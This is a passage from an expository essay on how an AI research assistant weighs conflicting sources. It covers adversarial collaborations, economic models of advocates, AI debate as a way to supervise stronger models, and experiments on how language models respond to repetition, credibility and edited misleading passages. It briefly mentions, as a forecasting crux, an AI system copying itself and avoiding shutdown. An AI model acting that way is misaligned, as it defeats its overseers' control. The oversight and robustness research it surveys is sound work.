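| Where does activity reveal what a person sees? | The front of the brain has this information | The back has it, and the front adds nothing | Both areas revealed whether the image was a face or an object. Only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned. |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | None of 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted pair of bursts. At the back, 25 of 657 tracked the duration, but information about which way a face was turned faded. |
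| Which areas synchronise? | The front and areas that respond to particular categories, briefly | Areas at the back, continuously | The measure chosen in advance supported neither theory. An exploratory one found brief synchrony that fitted the workspace theory. |

The consortium considered the missing second burst the most serious problem for the workspace theory and the missing continuous synchrony the most serious problem for integrated information theory. It declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Supporters of integrated information theory accepted that their third prediction had failed but counted the first two as successes. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the workspace theory's supporters also published their own interpretation of the data. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, an earlier commentary, judged from the first results that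 the workspace theory had done worse.

The wider dispute continued after the consortium announced the collaboration's first results in 2023. More than 100 researchers then signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, and PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the episode as a low point.

Neither camp had to abandon its theory, because the experiment tested claims about brain areas and not the mathematical ideas behind them. The consortium pointed out that a theorist can say consciousness arises in a different part of the brain and keep the rest of the theory. Researchers from both camps have continued to work together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for further tests in monkeys and mice.

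### Forecasts of AI risk

Opponents can also collaborate when no experiment could settle their dispute soon. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder and members of the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

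The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little influence on that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

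Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two groups also tended to have different cruxes, so evidence that would change one group's forecasts would often not change the other's. Sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while concerned participants cared more about progress in making AI systems safe.

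The most useful finding was that the two groups disagreed much more about timing than about long-run outcomes. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The headline forecasts of 0.12% and 20% don't show this pattern. All the forecasts date from 2023, so they may not represent what either group thinks now.

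### Why participants seldom change their minds

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people who had taken part in 13 collaborations. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. No one thought the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough.

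Small changes of mind can be reasonable. If a researcher is 90% sure of a hypothesis and then sees a result that is twice as likely under the rival, Bayes' theorem lowers that confidence only to 82%. Many collaborations also produce mixed results. One arbiter told Isch and colleagues that the results tended to show both sides had exaggerated beforehand, so neither had good reason to adopt the other's position.

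Some of the 13 disputes probably had a side that was mostly wrong, yet none of the 29 participants thought it was theirs, which is suspicious. Isch and colleagues suggest that people may interpret results in their own favour even in a carefully controlled project. Selection could also explain part of the pattern. The researchers contacted 87 people, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. People who suspect that their theory is weak may also refuse to join a collaboration.

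Opposing researchers do sometimes converge. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a set of pictures. The two camps disagreed about whether the overestimate would grow if the faces were also from a minority in the participants' own community. Language models extracted each side's claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined. The overestimate did grow, and afterwards the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together. The team didn't compare this project with one that used no AI, so the models may not have caused the convergence. The question was also much narrower than whether AI will destroy humanity, which probably made it easier for one result to matter to both sides.

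### What a joint paper is worth to a reader

A paper can be a good source even if its authors don't change their minds while working on it. Most participants in the survey rated their collaboration as better than their other work, and none rated it as worse. People who finish a difficult project may be inclined to praise it, but the arbiters had a stronger reason to value the collaborations. They could see which choices each team would have made alone, and thought these would often have led the teams to publish opposite conclusions with confidence.

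In *Severity and adversarial collaborations*, Mayo quotes another argument for trusting the results: each side has a strong motive to test the other's predictions severely. An opponent would notice a weak measure that a friendly reviewer might overlook.

The agreed conclusions are especially valuable because at least one side usually had a reason to resist them. Under the likelihood-ratio model, an advocate who declines to assert a favoured hypothesis provides useful evidence, and a joint paper often contains several such concessions. When Kahneman accepted that his own survey questions had measured unhappiness, readers had more reason to believe it than if a critic had said so.

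But two opponents can share a mistake, or both overlook the right answer. A collaboration can include more than two hypotheses. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes et al., 2025) tested three accounts of how political ideology relates to ignoring evidence, with 6,181 participants. Even so, someone has to think of each hypothesis and want to defend it.

An AI research assistant that finds a joint paper should rely most on the results and agreed conclusions, and treat any discussions the opponents wrote separately as one-sided sources. It should count the whole paper as one study, however many prominent opponents co-wrote it, and look for replications. It will find few joint papers, though. Isch and colleagues searched for adversarial collaborations with original data and identified only 18 projects.

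### When competing advocates can inform a reader

On most contested questions, opponents have written separately. A reader can still find and compare the best source from each side, which is the idea behind paired-advocate retrieval. Economists have studied when this should work.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analyse a decision-maker who depends on people who have a stake in the outcome and can hide evidence but can't falsify it. Suppose a regulator knows that a manufacturer has run five safety tests on a sweetener. If the manufacturer reports only three, the regulator can assume that the other two went badly. The manufacturer then benefits from revealing any hidden result that is better than the regulator assumed, and by repeating this reasoning the regulator learns everything that matters. A single biased source is therefore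 enough if the reader is sceptical and knows what the source could have revealed.

A reader who doesn't know how many tests exist can't draw that inference. Competition can help, but Milgrom and Roberts found that it isn't enough in general. It works if the parties' interests are opposed enough that, whenever the reader is about to reach a wrong conclusion, someone with the evidence to correct it wants to do so. A consumer group with access to all five tests would publish the two the manufacturer left out. But two manufacturers arguing over whose sweetener was safer might both stay silent about a risk their products shared.

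In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why two partisans can be better than one neutral investigator at gathering evidence. They consider investigators whose pay depends only on the final decision. If evidence turns up for only one side, that side wins, but if it turns up for both or neither, the status quo remains. Suppose a search for evidence on either side succeeds 60% of the time, and a neutral investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision changes the status quo. Searching on one side gives a 60% chance of the bonus, but searching on both gives only a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), because two successes cancel out. The investigator therefore stops after searching on one side.

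Two advocates don't have this problem. If each is paid only when their own side wins, each has a 24% chance of being paid after searching (0.6 × 0.4) and no chance otherwise, so a large enough bonus will make both search. But an advocate who finds evidence for the other side has a reason to hide it.

The model applies only loosely to authors, since most of them aren't paid according to which side wins. But they may have a similar incentive when journals and readers prefer a clear conclusion. Even an author with no prior opinion who finds strong evidence on one side has little to gain by looking for equally strong evidence on the other.

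### AI debates before a judge

Computer scientists have tested the same idea by having two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than the models do. The researchers mainly want to learn whether people could use such debates to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but an assistant comparing two advocates is in much the same position as the judge.

The first large experiments used questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with advice from a single person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. With human debaters, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters and reported 88% accuracy for human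 judges and 76% for AI judges, compared with 60% and 48% when the judges had no help. The debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so the experiment came close to meeting Milgrom and Roberts's condition that nobody can falsify evidence.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on questions about which people already have strong opinions. They recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Each judge rated a claim as true or false, then either questioned a single AI adviser or watched two argue over three rounds, and rated the claim again. The advisers, all versions of GPT-4o, were given reference sources and had to cite them.

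Judges were 4% to 10% more accurate after debates than after consulting one adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. On COVID-19 claims, the improvement was up to 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptical ones, so debate helped less where beliefs were more mistaken. AI judges that were not told whom to imitate were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%. An assistant with that accuracy would still misjudge nearly a third of such claims after hearing both sides.

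The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it would in ordinary use. A judge who always trusts an adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time will be right only half the time, but most real advisers at least try to be right. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat an adviser assigned an answer at random on every task they tried. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see.

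In a more realistic comparison, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them chat with GPT-3.5. Some also saw the model's arguments for both answers.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People who chatted with the model | 69% |
| People who also saw arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

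Seeing both sides brought people roughly back to the model's own accuracy, but not above it. These debates had only one round and used an old model, and the researchers caution that longer debates might work better. Still, a pair of advocates is probably a better source than one advocate picked at random, but not necessarily a better one than a single author who honestly tried to find the answer.

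In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 46% of judges' errors in debates between humans came from mistakes by the honest debater, such as missing the decisive passage. When the judge had only one adviser, 52% of the errors came from the adviser obscuring the evidence. A capable opponent can correct for an adviser who obscures evidence, but a debate can't make up for an honest side that argues badly.

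A judge's existing beliefs are another cause, since being able to look things up doesn't help much if people mostly look for confirmation. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers researched GPT-4's answers online, half with guidance from the model on what to check. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones, and the guidance produced no overall improvement.

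The rules of debate also remove one of the main benefits of adversarial collaboration. Kahneman and Hertwig's concessions were informative because each man was free to refuse them. Michael and colleagues allowed AI debaters to concede minor points but told them never to concede their main answer. A judge learns nothing from a debater's refusal to concede when the rules forbid conceding.

### Paired-advocate retrieval in practice

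An assistant that selects a source because of its conclusion can't treat that conclusion as evidence. If it searches for one advocate who thinks aspartame causes cancer and another who thinks it doesn't, it will find both whichever is right, so each verdict has a ratio of 1 in the likelihood-ratio model. The assistant can learn only from the evidence the advocates present and how well they answer each other.

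The assistant should write matching queries for each side, such as "evidence that aspartame causes cancer" and "evidence that aspartame does not cause cancer". It should then look for the advocate whom opponents take most seriously. The source that critics work hardest to answer is usually a better choice than the top search result. A weak advocate on one side would have the same effect as an honest debater who misses the decisive passage.

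The assistant should list each side's main evidence and open the original studies, because advocates can misdescribe them. For every important point, it should check whether the other side has replied and, if not, run a separate search. A missing reply counts against a side only if its supporters knew about the point and had time to answer. The assistant could also compare the sources in both orders, since the order can affect a model's judgement.

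The French cohort study of aspartame and its critique would make a natural pair. The critique's main objection, that the participants were unrepresentative, is a good reason to doubt that the result applies to everyone. But it doesn't explain why participants who consumed more aspartame had more cancer than other participants. By comparing the two sources, the assistant can see that they are partly about different questions, and that it next needs a study that separates the effect of aspartame from the effects of the reasons people use it.

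Leng's figures on the four heart-diet trials allow a rough comparison between reading paired advocates and preferring sources that weigh rival hypotheses. One supporter's review and one opponent's review, picked at random, would together cite about 2.7 of the four trials on average, assuming that reviewers in each camp were equally likely to cite any of the three trials other than Oslo. The average neutral review also cited about 2.7, so in that literature an assistant would have had to read two one-sided reviews to cover as much evidence as one neutral review. The pair would have been most useful when no neutral review was available, or as a check on what a neutral review had left out.

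The assistant should also run a third search, favouring neither side, to look for evidence that both have reason to ignore and hypotheses that neither defends. The economists' result does not hold if the two sides share an interest, as the two sweetener manufacturers did. Advocates on both sides of the heart-diet debate could also have overlooked a third explanation for the trials' results.

Pairing advocates is a poor method for settled questions. An assistant that needs one source for each side will find one arguing that the Earth is expanding and give it equal attention. Adversarial collaboration has some protection against this because a serious scientist has to think the dispute is worth months of work, while search results don't have to meet that standard. Before pairing advocates, the assistant should check that the rival hypothesis is still credible. If one side's evidence turns out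 to be much weaker, the assistant should say so instead of taking a position halfway between them.

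## How language models weigh the sources they are given

Collecting the best source from each side of a question helps only if the language model weighs each one appropriately. Researchers usually infer these weights from the model's answers. They give the model two documents that support opposite answers to a question and record which answer it chooses. Then they change one feature of one document and ask again. If the model chooses that document's answer more often, the change made the document more persuasive.

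### What makes a document persuasive to a model

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) applied this method to five models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat. Its dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with passages from web pages that Google returned. The researchers compared each passage with at least five that supported the opposite answer, and tried each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model gave that passage's answer.

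The researchers then had another model edit the passages that supported "yes". As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone either made little difference or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line to identify the question the passage was about raised the win rate substantially, though the line contained no evidence. Among the unedited passages, those that matched the question more closely also won more often with every model except GPT-4.

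Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, criticised ConflictingQA because the wording of its questions could push models towards one answer. This matters less for the edits, since both versions of a passage came with the same question. In their own benchmark, they used neutral wording and gave nine newer models human-written arguments about 107 issues disputed in the United States. The models changed their positions on many issues when the arguments favoured one side. But in 38.6% of combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it saw any arguments. One-sided arguments sometimes had no effect, and arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B more favourable to a ban. The weight a model gives a source therefore depends partly on what the model would have answered without it.

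Most of those issues are matters of opinion, so a change of position isn't necessarily a mistake. But models also follow the documents on factual questions. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* reports that models checking scientific claims and news rumours often reversed their verdicts when given evidence for the opposite side.

More recent models still respond to relevance, but the findings on style have changed somewhat. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. The researchers matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, then played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view. In the table, an odds ratio above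 1 means that replies with more of the feature were more likely to persuade.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio for people | Odds ratio for models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Less vocabulary in common with the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| More definite wording, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |

Links were associated with persuasion in ChangeMyView, but adding references did not make text more persuasive in ConflictingQA. These results are compatible. People who include links may also write better arguments, whereas Wan and colleagues changed the references and tried to keep the rest of the text the same. The ChangeMyView results are only correlations, so they don't show that adding a link would make a model more likely to agree.

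Definite wording had no clear effect on the models' judgements, which is encouraging for authors who hedge. But hedged sources may be at a disadvantage earlier, when a system selects text to use. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that AI search systems tend to extract material from assertive, explanatory prose, then write answers with fewer hedges than their sources. An answer could therefore use less text from a review that weighs two hypotheses, and omit some of the review's caution.

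### Repeated claims count as extra evidence

A search on a contested question usually returns more than two documents, and some repeat each other. To study this situation, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question.

For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave each of four models only documents that opposed the answer it had given before seeing any evidence. The models changed their answers on 63% to 68% of questions when the documents were distinct, and on 70% to 77% when they were all paraphrases of a single document. Paraphrases add no evidence, so they should have been less persuasive than distinct documents.

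The paraphrases' cleaner prose might partly explain their advantage, since a language model wrote them and the distinct documents were ordinary web text. It doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because for Llama-3.1-70B, one or two distinct documents worked better than one or two paraphrases, and the paraphrases overtook them only as more were added.

When Naphade started by giving the models one document for each answer, repetition had less effect and the models needed more evidence to change their answers. In this setting, Llama-3.1-70B was swayed more by distinct documents than by paraphrases, although some smaller models were still swayed more by paraphrases in some tests. This supports paired-advocate retrieval, provided that the assistant doesn't collect several versions of one advocate's argument.

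The order of the documents also mattered, but less. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 percentage points more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting that answer came first. The order of search results on a page had a much larger effect in Xiao and Yu's experiment, where an agent could leave the second document unopened. An assistant can average out a small order effect by asking the model twice with the documents reversed, but this doesn't help with a page it never read.

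### Institutional sources lose to repetition

The GroupQA documents did not identify their publishers. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether a source's identity affects which claim a model accepts. The researchers took fictional people, buildings and organisations from an existing dataset, NeoQA, and altered their details to make pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. Because the facts were fictional, the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The researchers then measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to fictional newspapers, government agencies, social media users or named individuals.

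Of the 13 openly available models tested, 11 favoured government agencies and newspapers over both kinds of individual. Government agencies generally ranked above newspapers. All 13 models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. This is a crude version of ranking by authority, and it would not settle a dispute between two institutions.

Repeating a claim was enough to reverse the models' preference for institutional sources. The researchers paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways.

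| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 |

In the first two arrangements, every model switched to the social media claim. In the third, the models continued to favour the government agency. They responded strongly to a second copy from the same user but only weakly to a second user. This is backwards, because only the second user could provide independent evidence.

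An assistant should therefore merge repeated claims into one entry before the model reads them, while keeping a list of the sources that made them. It should also check whether those sources obtained the claim independently, because deleting every similar document could remove real confirmation. Schuster and colleagues instead trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources conflicted.

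The experiment used tables of equally plausible facts and made the models choose an answer without reasoning first. Real documents also vary in style and in how well they support their claims, so the size of the effect may differ. But established names can matter on real web pages too. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) tested AI search on product pages and found that a page's original brand name improved its rank by 0.42 positions more than rewriting its text did, on a five-position scale. The study didn't cover contested questions, where a well-known publisher's name could similarly outweigh a better argument.

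### Where information about a source helps

If models don't reliably judge credibility themselves, an assistant could use ratings from elsewhere. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this, using publisher ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check at different points in the process. Their dataset, CONFACT, contains 611 claims for which Google returned web pages on both sides.

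They scored the answers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to performance on true and false claims. About 80% of the claims were false, so a system that rejected every claim would have an accuracy of about 80% but a macro-F1 of only 44.

| How the system used the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Removed pages from publishers with low credibility | 66.3 | 71.0 |
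| Ranked passages by relevance and credibility together | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Showed the model each publisher's background beside its passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Showing the model the background when it wrote its answer improved the scores by about two points, while using credibility in the ranking lowered them by about three. Ge and colleagues suggest that a credible publisher's page may not contain the most relevant evidence, and that reducing a detailed description to a single number loses information. Taking a majority vote among the passages did much worse than any of these methods, scoring about 46, barely better than rejecting every claim.

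A preference for sources that weigh rival hypotheses could have the same weakness if an assistant used it only to rank pages. A page that weighs two hypotheses might displace a one-sided page with the most important data. It may be safer to keep both pages and tell the model what each contributes, for example that one compares the explanations and the other reports the original trial. CONFACT tested publishers' credibility, not their treatment of rival hypotheses, so this suggestion still needs testing.

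A model may not properly use the information it is given about reliability. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) describes artificial conflicts in which models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit statements about reliability. That tendency would help with out-of-date pages, but an assistant comparing an old randomised trial with a new opinion piece could give the date too much weight.

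### What instructions can change

The easiest remedy is to tell the model how to treat its sources. Schuster and colleagues instructed models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This strengthened the models' preference for institutional sources, but in most cases didn't fully restore the ranking they had followed before the repetition.

An instruction to trust the documents can also make answers worse. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave each system questions it had answered correctly without documents, along with a passage they had edited to support a wrong answer. One version of the instructions told the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the other allowed it to rely on what it already knew.

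With bad evidence, the stricter instruction increased the rate at which systems adopted the wrong answer by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across three sets of questions. For GPT-5.6 on one set of trivia questions, the rate rose from about 8% to 20%. When the passages were unedited, the stricter instruction barely raised average accuracy on that set.

The systems could already answer these questions. On a question about new research, a model's existing answer may be out of date, and letting it override the documents could be a mistake. A better instruction, which RAG-Stress did not test, would be to point out any conflict between the documents and the model's existing knowledge, then look for evidence that could resolve it.

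The position of the wrong answer in the passage also mattered. Under the stricter instruction, systems adopted it in 37% of the trivia trials when it appeared near the end and 30% when it appeared in the middle, though the difference was not consistent across all the systems. Where it does occur, a comparative source might have more influence if its verdict comes last than if several pages of discussion follow it.

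*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes an instruction closer to the aim of comparative preference. The instruction warns the model that the documents may lean to one side and tells it not to accept a conclusion because the document is longer or more strongly worded. The model must weigh the strongest evidence on each side and report any real disagreement. A model should examine both sides with equal care, but asking it to give them "equal" weight is risky, because doing so after finding that one side is much weaker would create false balance.

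### Why a model's own explanation is not enough

An assistant might try to check its judgement by asking the model which source influenced it most. Naphade tested this with Llama-3.1-70B by comparing the document it named with the one whose removal changed its answer most. The two matched on only 26% of questions. A random guess among the nine documents would match about 11% of the time, so the model's replies were somewhat informative but not reliable. Some of the errors may have been near misses, because removing either of two similar documents might change the answer by almost the same amount.

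Other experiments found the same gap between a model's judgements and its behaviour. Wan and colleagues found little relationship between how a model rated a passage on its own and how often it sided with that passage over a conflicting one. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, then compared their answers with their choices when the sources conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model had a clear preference in one test and the opposite preference in the other.

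Longer explanations may not help either. When Naphade asked models to reason step by step after giving an answer, the average probability of "yes" changed by less than half a percentage point. This result provides little evidence about models that reason at length before they answer.

An assistant can measure how much each document influences its answer by removing one document at a time and generating the answer again. With nine documents, this takes nine extra runs. If the conclusion depends on one document, the assistant should check that document carefully. If the conclusion stays the same after each removal, the assistant should remove groups of documents that repeat the same study, because the answer can still rely on the remaining copies when only one is removed.

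### When a short passage reverses a source's verdict

Many systems give the model only the part of each page that best matches the question, as Cattan and colleagues did. In ConflictingQA, software divided each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, represented the meaning of the question and of each window as a list of numbers, and kept the window whose list most closely matched the question's. GroupQA kept only the best-matching paragraph of each page.

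Cutting a page in this way can make a balanced source look one-sided, and it might even reverse the author's verdict. Suppose a review says "Critics argue that aspartame is linked to cancer" and summarizes their evidence. Three pages later, the author concludes that "the association disappears once we account for body weight". The first sentence closely matches a user's question about aspartame and cancer, but the conclusion contains neither word. The software could therefore keep the critics' case and discard the reply, and the model would count the review as evidence for the view its author rejects.

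A one-sided page is much less vulnerable, since nearly every passage in it supports the same answer. The problem therefore mainly affects sources that weigh rival hypotheses, which are the ones the proposed preference would select.

Extraction errors could erase the comparative source's advantage in the likelihood-ratio model. The comparative author's verdict had a ratio of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). If extraction reverses the verdict 20% of the time, the source appears to assert a true hypothesis with probability (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2), or 0.68, and a false one with probability 0.32. The ratio then falls to about 2.1. If extraction reversed a third of the verdicts, the ratio would be 1.5, the same as the advocate's.

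These reversal rates are made up. The argument is an inference from how extraction works and doesn't establish how often reversals happen. But in ConflictingQA's aspartame example, a shorter excerpt from either passage could support the opposite answer. The passage supporting "yes" also reports that studies of human populations had found artificial sweeteners safe, and the passage supporting "no" mentions both IARC's classification and the French cohort.

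CONFACT provides the closest experimental evidence. On a subset of 287 claims, Llama 3.1's macro-F1 fell from 66.5 to 57.5 when it received the five best sentences instead of the five best paragraphs, and Qwen-2's fell from 68.1 to 62.3. Ge and colleagues explain that isolated sentences often lack the context needed to resolve a dispute. But five sentences also contain much less evidence than five paragraphs, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from misread verdicts.

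The way researchers build their datasets can hide the problem. Wan and colleagues discarded a passage if the model they were testing assigned it a different answer from its label. This was a sensible way to remove labelling errors, but it would also have excluded any comparative source whose extracted passage seemed to support the opposite of the source's verdict. Naphade discarded documents labelled neutral, which would have excluded sources that weighed both sides without choosing one. Results from these datasets may therefore apply better to one-sided sources than to comparative ones.

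Reading the full page avoids the extraction problem, but it takes more computing time, and a model may still miss an important sentence in a long document. The assistant could instead retrieve the abstract and conclusion along with the best-matching passage, which takes less computing time than reading the full page. Before using the source, it could record the source's verdict, quote the sentence that states it, and check that the sentence expresses the author's own view. Simply retrieving more passages may not help. In CONFACT, retrieving ten paragraphs instead of five did not improve performance.

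### Does answering the other side make a source more persuasive?

No experiment appears to have tested how language models respond to the same document with and without a discussion of counterarguments, but several have studied related questions. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave five models three to seven short arguments for one side of a political, historical or religious question. The arguments usually made a model more likely to agree with that side, and never less likely. In one set-up, the share of questions on which gpt-oss-120b answered "yes" rose from 13% to 60%.

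In Cisneros-Velarde's experiment, arguments taken from other questions were less persuasive, so the content mattered, not just the extra text. But the experiment didn't include a version that answered objections. Triedman and Shmatikov compared one-sided sets of arguments with balanced ones, but each argument supported only one side. Neither experiment shows how a model would treat a single author who states a rival hypothesis and explains why it is wrong.

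Existing results suggest that discussing a rival hypothesis could make a source either less or more persuasive to a model. The discussion adds material that supports the rival, and a model that responds to repetition might count it as further support for that side. But Chen and colleagues found that models were more often persuaded by replies that shared vocabulary with the post they disputed, and an author who answers a rival will usually repeat some of its terms. This is only weak evidence that answering the rival would help, because shared vocabulary is a poor measure of whether an argument engages with its opponent.

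A direct test could use two longer versions of a one-sided article, one with an added paragraph that states and answers the strongest objection, and the other with an equally long paragraph of further support. Researchers would pair each version with the same opposing articles, in both orders, and compare how often the model sides with each version. They would need to test articles that reach the right answer and articles that reach the wrong one, because a rebuttal that makes every article more persuasive would not make the model more accurate. Repeating the test with extracted passages would show how often the model mistakes the objection for the author's conclusion.

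## How source selection affects calibration

An assistant's sources can affect how confident it is in an answer. If they mention only one answer, it may be too confident. If they give a weak rival as much space as a strong one, it may not be confident enough. The Brier score penalizes both mistakes. It is the average, over many questions, of the squared difference between the probability the assistant stated and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and an assistant that always says 50% scores 0.25.

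Suppose that on contested questions the assistant's favoured answer is right 7 times in 10. If it states 90% each time, it scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, an average of 0.25. Always stating 50% would score the same, even though the assistant usually picks the right answer. Stating 70% would lower the score to 0.21. On settled questions, where the favoured answer is right 99 times in 100, stating 70% scores 0.094 and stating 99% scores 0.010.

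| How often the favoured answer is right | Score for stating 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.294 |
| 99% | 0.250 | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

If the assistant states probability *p* and is right with frequency *q*, its expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where the second term is the penalty for poor calibration. One-sided sources encourage overconfidence on contested questions. If the assistant states 90% on these but is right 70% of the time, the penalty is 0.04. False balance encourages underconfidence on settled questions. If the assistant states 70% on these but is right 99% of the time, the penalty is 0.084.

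A policy that makes an assistant more cautious about everything can therefore do harm. Suppose it lowers the stated probability from 90% to 70% on every question. The assistant gains 0.04 on each contested question and loses 0.076 on each settled one, so it benefits overall only if more than about two thirds of the questions are contested. A good policy would lower confidence mainly where the assistant is likely to be wrong.

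### Considering the opposite

According to *Known Unknowns* (2015), much of the research on overconfidence attributes it to people's tendency to seek evidence for the answer they favour, or to give that evidence too much weight. If this is right, people should become better calibrated when they think about why they might be wrong.

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In one experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way, then ten more for which they had to write down every reason they could think of for and against each answer before choosing.

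| | Ordinary answers | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Slightly less than half of the improvement in the Brier score came from better calibration. The rest came from getting more answers right and from assigning higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, although neither change was statistically significant. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an assistant that is right 70% of the time and assigns a 70% probability to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to trust.

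In another experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then gave one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Giving a reason for the answer had no effect, probably because people already think of such reasons. Giving a reason against it significantly improved calibration. Giving one of each did not, which surprised Koriat and colleagues. They found that people who gave both often wrote a contrary reason that merely qualified the supporting one. They also excluded 11 people who had been told to argue against their own answer but mostly argued for it.

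Authors can mention an objection only to qualify their main argument, which is another reason to check that a source presents the rival hypothesis in its strongest form.

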